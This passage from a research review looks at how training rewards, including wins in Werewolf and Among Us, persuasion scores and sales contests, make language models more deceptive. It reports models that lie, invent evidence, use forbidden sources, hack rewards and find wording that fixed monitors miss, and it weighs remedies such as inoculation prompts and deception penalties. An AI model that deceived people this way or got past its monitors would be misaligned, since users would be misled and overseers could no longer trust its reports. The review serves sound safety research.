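| Training data | Deception rate, correct answers | Deception rate, subtly wrong answers | Deception rate, severely wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 24.7% | 31.6% | 26.8% |
| Mathematics | 24.0% | 24.3% | 31.1% |
| Medicine | 22.2% | 29.4% | 34.5% |

The medical result is the clearest. The model gave 39 deceptive answers out of 176 (22%) after training on correct data and 61 out of 177 (34%) after training on severely wrong data. With so few questions, differences of less than about 9 percentage points could be chance, and most of the other differences in the table are that small. The evidence that subtly wrong answers spread deception is therefore weaker than the evidence that severely wrong ones do.

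Hu and colleagues also tested something closer to an influence reward. A model acted as a therapist for simulated users, who rated its replies, and then trained on the highest-rated conversations. Biased users wanted the therapist to endorse harmful ideas, such as going on a drinking binge. The deception rate was 27.9 percent with no biased users, 30.5 percent when a tenth of the users were biased, and 36.5 percent when all of them were. The increase to 30.5 percent could easily be chance, but the increase to 36.5 percent suggests that training a model to please biased users can make it less honest elsewhere, even when nobody asks it to lie.

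MASK may not measure lying. In one of its scenarios, the model is a secret service agent who has to reassure the president after a security breach. When Smith and colleagues gave this scenario to Gemini 2.5 Pro, it replied in the style of a novel, describing a ramrod-straight posture and an unwavering gaze. When asked directly, most of the models they tested rated most MASK scenarios as much less plausible than real instructions. A low score may therefore mean that a model is willing to play a dishonest character. Implausible scenarios alone don't explain the results from Hu and colleagues, since all their models faced the same scenarios and only the training data differed. But the training may have made the models more willing to play a role rather than more willing to deceive someone they believe is real.

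The same doubt applies to a model playing a werewolf. Everyone in the game knows that some players will lie, so a model that lies in that role is arguably only following the rules.

### Asking for the bad behavior

If a model has permission to misbehave during training, the misbehavior may spread less. Two groups tested this idea in 2025 under the name inoculation prompting. They added an instruction requesting the unwanted behavior to the training examples, then tested the model without the instruction.

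Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tested inoculation prompting on a harmless habit. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, half in Spanish and half in French. On new questions, the model used Spanish about 60 percent of the time and French about 40 percent. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish examples only, the model learned to answer in French. They argue that the instruction already makes the Spanish answers likely, so training on them does less to change which language the model uses in general.

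They then studied emergent misalignment by training GPT-4.1 on three datasets, one of insecure code, one of reward hacking on low-stakes tasks and one of odd tastes in art and music. Each made the model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Adding the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples removed almost all of this effect, although the model still learned the narrow behavior. An irrelevant instruction of similar length didn't help, so the content of the instruction mattered.

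Earlier work found that training on insecure code does much less damage when the user in the examples asks for the code for educational purposes. Tan and colleagues argue that this context also works as an inoculation. The educational request is the closest parallel to a game, because both give an innocent reason for behavior that would otherwise look malicious.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, got similar results with more ordinary faults. They trained a model on programs that passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer. When the training instructions asked for programs that work only on that test, the model later wrote correct programs more often and cheated less. They also trained a model on replies from an online debating forum that were both persuasive and abusive. Asking for a mean and disrespectful reply during training made the model less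 abusive afterward and slightly more persuasive.

Instructions that more strongly elicited the behavior before training worked better. The correlation was 0.57 for hard-coding in one model, 0.57 for flattery, 0.69 for abuse and 0.90 for a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. Small changes in wording could still ruin the effect. For example, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" protected against flattery much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct."

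All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) comes closer to training on rewards, and reports that models became clearly more misaligned as they learned to reward hack, while models that never learned to hack did not. With instructions that presented the hacking as acceptable, the models that hacked scored about the same on misalignment as those that never had.

*Shallow Beliefs* also tested whether a general belief could replace the instruction. The researchers trained a model on synthetic documents until it maintained, even in debate, that reward hacking was compatible with good behavior, but this did not inoculate the model. If the same holds for games, the text a model reads while it plays probably has to permit lying, even if the model already knows that people lie in Werewolf.

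### How much permission a game gives

A game's instructions do give the model some permission to deceive. They tell a werewolf its role and that it wins by staying hidden, and Jin and colleagues used instructions that openly encouraged deception. By Tan and colleagues' reasoning, a werewolf's lies should then be unsurprising and have little effect on the model's general character. This would fit the finding that training on games left the share of truthful AI-LieDar dialogues about the same.

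But telling a model its role permits lying less explicitly than an inoculation prompt, which instructs it to lie. Wichers and colleagues found that weaker instructions tend to be less effective at keeping trained behavior from spreading to other settings. Training also more than doubled how often Qwen3-4B framed innocent players, to well above the rate the role alone had elicited, and this increase is the part most likely to spread.

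The permission to lie also does not cover every player. The rules of Among Us give crewmates no reason to think they should invent evidence, yet the crewmates that Sarkar and colleagues trained often did so and won. For the model, this seems closer to the wrong medical answers than to a werewolf's bluff. If game training does make models less honest elsewhere, the majority side's lies may contribute more than the hidden side's.

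Permission can also confine a behavior to certain situations without removing it. Tan and colleagues could still elicit broad misalignment from their inoculated models with fairly innocuous instructions about writing code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) also warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers. For a policy trained on Werewolf, the likely trigger is a situation that resembles the game, with a role, a secret and someone to persuade. A sales assistant who knows about a faulty zipper is in that situation. A test of ordinary factual questions could miss the problem.

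Researchers could test the effect of permission by training two copies of a model on the same game with the same reward. They would tell one copy that all the players in the game have agreed to bluffing. For the other, they would describe the same events as a real workplace investigation and not mention lying. They would then test both copies on AI-LieDar and on questions that give them no reason to lie. If permission limits how far deception spreads, the copy trained on the workplace version should be less honest.

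## What the games suggest about training rewards in general

Deception increases reward in social deduction games because the policy earns its reward by winning, the listeners don't know everything the speaker knows, and the reward doesn't depend on whether statements are true. Each of these features also appears in training outside games, though often in a weaker form.

### A reward for success

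He and colleagues call the result of a game a verifiable reward, the usual term for a reward that a program can check, such as whether a mathematics answer is right. In mathematics the program checks the model's answer itself, but in Werewolf it checks only who won, not what anyone said. Sales, votes and clicks are verifiable in the same limited sense.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to win over audiences with sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. The models wrote two versions of each message, and 20 simulated readers, played by GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, chose between them. The readers saw the messages but not the product descriptions or articles behind them. Each model then learned to imitate the version that most readers preferred and, in the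 runs below, to predict the readers' comments as well. This is supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning in the strict sense, but it favors success in much the same way. GPT-4o compared the messages with their sources to find false or misleading claims.

| Task and model | Share won against the untrained model | Misstatements before training | Misstatements after training |
|---|---|---|---|
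| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misstatements became more common in five of the six cases, despite instructions to stay truthful, but most of the changes are small. Each test used 1,024 products, candidates or articles, and Qwen wrote about four more misleading sales pitches after training than before. Only the rise in its inaccurate social media posts, from about 17 to 49, is clearly too large to be chance. Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate.

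The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it is. It pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales from Llama trained only on the preferred pitches with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing from Llama trained on the comments too. Its election figures also combine results from two different models.

Training does seem to have made Llama more persuasive. People preferred the trained model's pitch to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent. It is less clear whether the audience's preferences caused the extra misstatements, because any further training might make a model less careful with facts. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the increase comes from selecting the winners.

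### Listeners who cannot see everything

A reward can respond only to what the evaluator sees. Let *J* be what a policy is really worth and let Δ be the amount by which the evaluator overrates it. If *h* is the best policy but the evaluator gives a worse policy, *s*, a score at least as high, then

$$\Delta(s) - \Delta(h) \ge J(h) - J(s)$$

Suppose an honest agent answers 45 percent of questions correctly and the evaluator accurately rates it 0.45. Another agent copies its answers from a forbidden source. An evaluator who knew about the copying would rate this agent 0, but one who doesn't know rates it 1. This overrating of 1 is larger than the 0.45 of real value lost by copying, so training favors copying.

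Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, tested this on three small models. In SearchQA, the agent answers factual questions by searching, but it can also reach a forbidden source of correct answers. In WebShop, it buys products to match an instruction and has two restricted tools that would make the job easier. In a role-playing task, it plays a professional who has made a mistake or has a hidden aim, and a user asks about it. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded visible success. The researchers then changed the evaluation and continued training. A second model, the monitor, now read the agent's whole record and reported deception.

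| Behavior and model | Untrained | Rewarded for success | With the changed evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA, used the forbidden source: Gemma-3-4B | 0.2% | 99.7% | 0.0% |
| SearchQA, used the forbidden source: Qwen3-4B | 0.9% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| SearchQA, used the forbidden source: Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Role-play, deceived the user: Gemma-3-4B | 88.3% | 93.4% | 6.3% |
| Role-play, deceived the user: Qwen3-4B | 80.9% | 76.7% | 9.4% |
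| Role-play, deceived the user: Qwen3-8B | 69.0% | 30.9% | 7.2% |

Li and colleagues write that training for success raised deception to nearly 100 percent in all three tasks. Their figures support this only for SearchQA, and only if using the forbidden source counts as deception. The agents presented that source's answers as coming from an ordinary search in just 5 to 15 percent of cases, so they mostly learned to break a rule rather than to hide that they had broken it. In WebShop, the trained agents used restricted tools about once per purchase, which was less often than the untrained models did.

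In the role-playing task, deception became less common in both Qwen models. The larger one may have found honest replies that also earned a high reward. Its task performance score under the changed evaluation was 2.4, not far below the 3.2 it reached when rewarded for success alone. The two smaller models lost much more by being honest. Qwen3-4B, for instance, fell from 2.4 to −0.9. A reward for success therefore seems most likely to produce deception when the model has no honest way to do nearly as well.

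Models that have not been trained for the task can also behave differently depending on what their listeners know. In *Four Bridges* (2026), a game in which one player has private information, frontier models behaved deceptively 73 percent of the time on average, ranging from 6 to 100 percent. When the other players knew that somebody had private information but not who, deception fell in six of the eight models but stayed high in Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6. However, players who doubted the informed player also made less use of its honest information.

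### No term for truth

Ordinary training often rewards truth, but such a reward discourages falsehood only in the statements it covers. SearchQA, for example, rewarded correct answers but not a correct account of how the agent had found them.

Persuasion training may have no such term at all. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, trained Qwen3-4B to persuade simulated people to accept a proposal about health care, money, work, education or personal life. Another model, Qwen3-14B, played the listener, with a hidden personality and reasons for resisting. After each reply, the training program privately asked the listener three yes-or-no questions: whether the persuader understood its worries, whether the persuader was persuasive, and whether it felt more open to the proposal. The influence reward for turn *t* was

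$$r_t = \frac{B_t - B_{t-1}}{2}$$

where *B* is the average, over the three questions, of the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". If the listener's "yes" rises from 10 to 60 percent on every question, and it otherwise answers "no", *B* rises from −0.8 to 0.2 and the persuader earns 0.5. Liu and colleagues gave this reward half weight and added a larger one for the result, from 3 for full acceptance to −3 for rejection, adjusted by a judge's score for strategy.

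| How the persuader learned | Full acceptance in 120 new scenarios |
|---|---|
| No training | 5.0% |
| Result only | 24.2% |
| Result and judge's score | 35.8% |
| Result, judge's score and influence reward at half weight | 52.5% |
| Result, judge's score and influence reward at full weight | 30.0% |
| Influence reward only | 19.2% |

The influence reward helped with credit assignment. Without it, all four attempts at the same scenario earned the same reward in 21 percent of cases, which left GRPO no difference to learn from. Adding the influence reward made these ties much less common. When it was given full weight, the policy made listeners just as receptive but got fewer of them to commit. Each setting had only one run, and Liu and colleagues picked the best saved version using the same 120 scenarios, so the exact figures are probably too favorable.

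They neither rewarded the persuader for telling the truth nor measured whether it did. In one scenario, a hospital's chief medical officer has to persuade a doctor to give up a treatment protocol he helped develop. The accreditation body has already objected to the protocol, so the hospital could lose its status as a top-level trauma center, but the doctor will resist harder at any hint of an administrative motive. Rewarding the persuader for shifting the doctor's beliefs therefore encourages leaving out the strongest real reason for the change, which is a partial lie. In another conversation, a promise of a 30-day trial with "no forms, no committees" earned 72 percent of the influence reward, and the reward did not depend on whether anyone could keep that promise.

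These results don't show that the trained persuader lied. Much of its improvement came from asking about the listener's concerns before offering a detailed plan, which an honest persuader would also do. But not measuring whether its claims were true is a serious gap, because fabrications rose sharply when Wei and colleagues rewarded belief change alone.

### How far the comparison goes

Werewolf is zero-sum: one side can win only if the other loses. An assistant and its user usually want much the same thing, which is a good reason to expect less deception from ordinary training, but shared interests don't entirely remove the pressure to deceive. A seller and a customer both benefit from a suitable purchase, yet two sellers competing for that customer are in a zero-sum contest, as in El and Zou's task. In SearchQA, the agents had no opponent and still learned to break the rule.

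Werewolf also permits lying, but a reward can produce bad conduct without permission. El and Zou's models had instructions to be truthful, and Li and colleagues' agents used a source that the rules forbade. The results of inoculation prompting suggest that permission could even make games the milder case.

The assigned roles are a more serious difference. A werewolf starts with a secret and knows that it will lose if the others find out. Most assistants start with nothing to hide, although an agent can acquire a secret by making a mistake or taking a shortcut. There is little evidence that training then teaches it to conceal that secret. Li and colleagues' role-playing task gave the agent its secret, and in SearchQA, where the agent created its own, concealment was uncommon. Zhang and colleagues add that games have unusually explicit hidden facts, discrete decisions and clear team goals,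 whereas people in real settings may disagree about what counts as success.

Finally, most of the trained models are small. He and colleagues trained models of up to 32 billion parameters, but they report deception tests only for the 4-billion-parameter model. *Four Bridges* shows that much larger models also deceive when a game gives them a reason to, so small size doesn't explain the behavior. The wide variation in deception between models suggests that their earlier training matters a great deal. But these results don't show what a reward for winning would add, and a larger model may be better at finding an honest way to succeed, as Qwen3-8B perhaps did.

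Social deduction games most resemble training in which a model competes for an audience that can't check its claims, as in advertising or campaigning. They are less like the training of a coding or research assistant whose users can inspect the work and whose reward depends on whether the work is correct.

### Scoring truthfulness

The most direct remedy is to penalize deception. Li and colleagues' changed evaluation does this with the reward

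$$R = R_{\text{obs}} - \lambda V$$

where *R*<sub>obs</sub> is the reward for visible success, *V* is positive when the monitor exposes deception and λ sets the penalty. For each accusation, the monitor has to name the behavior, quote the evidence and explain the connection. A program rejects quotations that aren't in the record, and a fixed model, the verifier, judges whether the evidence supports the accusation. The monitor earns reward for sound accusations and loses it for unsound ones, so it keeps learning as the agent changes.

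Suppose copying always gives the right answer and earns 1, honest searching earns 0.45 on average, and a confirmed accusation subtracts 1. If the monitor exposes a share *q* of the copying, copying earns 1 − *q* on average, which is less than honest searching earns once *q* passes 55 percent. In the tests on SearchQA, the monitor exposed between 76 and 91 percent of the copying, depending on the verifier model. Li and colleagues also proved that agents and monitors are honest in equilibrium if the penalty exceeds the gain from deception and the verifier's errors are small enough.

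The results depended heavily on the details of the monitoring. With a fixed monitor that only gave a verdict, deception in the role-playing task first fell, then rose to 80 to 87 percent as agents found wording that the monitor missed and training reinforced it. Without the program that checks quotations, the verifier accepted about half of the unsound accusations, and the agents went back to using the forbidden source almost every time. When everything worked, the agents didn't have to give up success. In SearchQA, 38 to 47 percent of answers were correct without the forbidden source, compared with 16 to 33 percent before any training.

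In this evaluation, the monitor sees the whole record and deception now lowers the reward. Because both changes were made together, the results don't show whether either would be enough alone, though the fixed monitor's failure suggests that penalties from a weak observer are not enough.

None of the projects that trained models on social deduction games used a general penalty for deception. A penalty for false claims would be easy to add, but a werewolf would still have to hide its role to win, so it could switch from outright lies to partial ones, which are harder to score.

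### Rewarding only accurate beliefs

A reward for the listener's accuracy avoids part of that problem, because it makes no difference whether a falsehood or a clever omission misled the listener. If *b* is the listener's estimate that a player is a werewolf and *z* is 1 for a werewolf and 0 for anyone else, the reward could be

$$|b_{\text{before}} - z| - |b_{\text{after}} - z|$$

When Farah raises Goran's suspicion of Carla from 0.5 to 0.7, an ordinary influence reward gives her 0.2. This one would give her −0.2, because Carla is innocent.

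Researchers have tried this idea outside hidden-role games. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) introduces belief misalignment, a measure of how far a conversation leaves the listener's beliefs from the truth. It matched human judgments of deception more closely than the other measures tested, and using it as a reward in reinforcement learning substantially reduced deception. The method requires known facts and measurable beliefs, so Li and colleagues consider it a poor fit for open-ended work.

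Even so, a reward for accurate beliefs needs a check on the statements themselves, as the crewmates' invented evidence in Among Us showed.

Zhang and colleagues propose scoring three things: whether the agent understands the situation, whether its message has the intended effect, and whether that effect serves an appropriate goal. They also suggest limits based on truthfulness, consent, the user's autonomy and openness about uncertainty. They haven't trained a model with these limits, but they have trained models on understanding alone by rewarding correct guesses about hidden roles. In Avalon, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at identifying players' sides rose from about 55 to 78 percent. This reward doesn't encourage the model to mislead anyone, though a model that reads people well may also be better at deceiving them later.

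### Varied opponents and honesty tests

Several groups have trained or tested policies against varied opponents, but their aim was to make the policies win more widely, not to make them honest. Variety might well make deception worse by removing tricks that work on only one listener and leaving those that work on many. Liu and colleagues' persuader trained against one model playing many different personalities, and it also persuaded models it had not trained against. It won full acceptance from GPT-5.6 Luna in 75 percent of 60 scenarios and from Claude Haiku 4.5 in 45 percent, more than any of the three untrained persuaders in the comparison. Opponents that can check claims and adapt seem more promising than opponents that are only varied. With an untrained version of Li and colleagues' monitor, the agent still used the forbidden source in 25 to 97 percent of SearchQA answers, while training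 the monitor alongside the agent reduced that to zero.

Testing honesty before and after training can help researchers decide when to stop training or change the reward, though it doesn't prevent deception. He and colleagues ran such a test with AI-LieDar, and El and Zou checked their models' messages before and after training. Most of the projects that trained game-playing agents didn't test honesty outside the game. There isn't much practical excuse for leaving out such a test, since He and colleagues' was tiny compared with their training.

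A useful test has to count partial lies and include situations where the model has no reason to lie. *Four Bridges* could serve as a further test, because methods developed elsewhere for reducing deception also worked in its new game. It also checks that the model can still play properly, which catches models that seem honest only because they have stopped functioning.

### Grading the risk of the research

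The European Union's AI Act bans some deceptive AI systems from the market but exempts research and development. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) proposes filling this gap with four Deception Research Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Researchers score a project from 1 to 4 on how many ethical principles its misuse could violate, how severe the harm would be, whether it would be reversible, how many people it could affect and how vulnerable they are. The highest score sets the level, regardless of the researchers' intent.

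| Level | Main safeguards added | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ethics approval and documentation | Aitchison and colleagues' soldiers, who deceive through movement |
| 2 | Restricted access to code and limits on published detail | The Werewolf agent trained with latent space policy optimization |
| 3 | Detection and mitigation methods, monitoring and outside review | Models trained to write insecure code without saying so |
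| 4 | Notice to regulators, security audits and restricted publication | A system that hides corporate benefits in amendments to real bills |

Starace and colleagues put the Werewolf agent at level 2 because its method of producing deceptive language could work elsewhere, even if the trained agent could not. This seems reasonable, but it means its developers would not have to work on detection, which is required only from level 3. The rating also depends on judgment about what might transfer. An honesty test outside the game would give the raters evidence, and a clear rise in deception there would be a good reason to move a project up a level.

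The scheme is voluntary. Only its authors have scored the eight example projects, so nobody knows whether other raters would agree. It also works best when researchers set out to build something deceptive. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that it would not have flagged Cicero in advance. Meta designed Cicero, an agent for the negotiation game Diplomacy, to be largely honest, but the agent filtered out messages that would have revealed hostile plans. A team that trains an agent to sell products or answer questions would have even less reason to apply for a rating, although El and Zou, and Li and colleagues, found misconduct in that kind of training.
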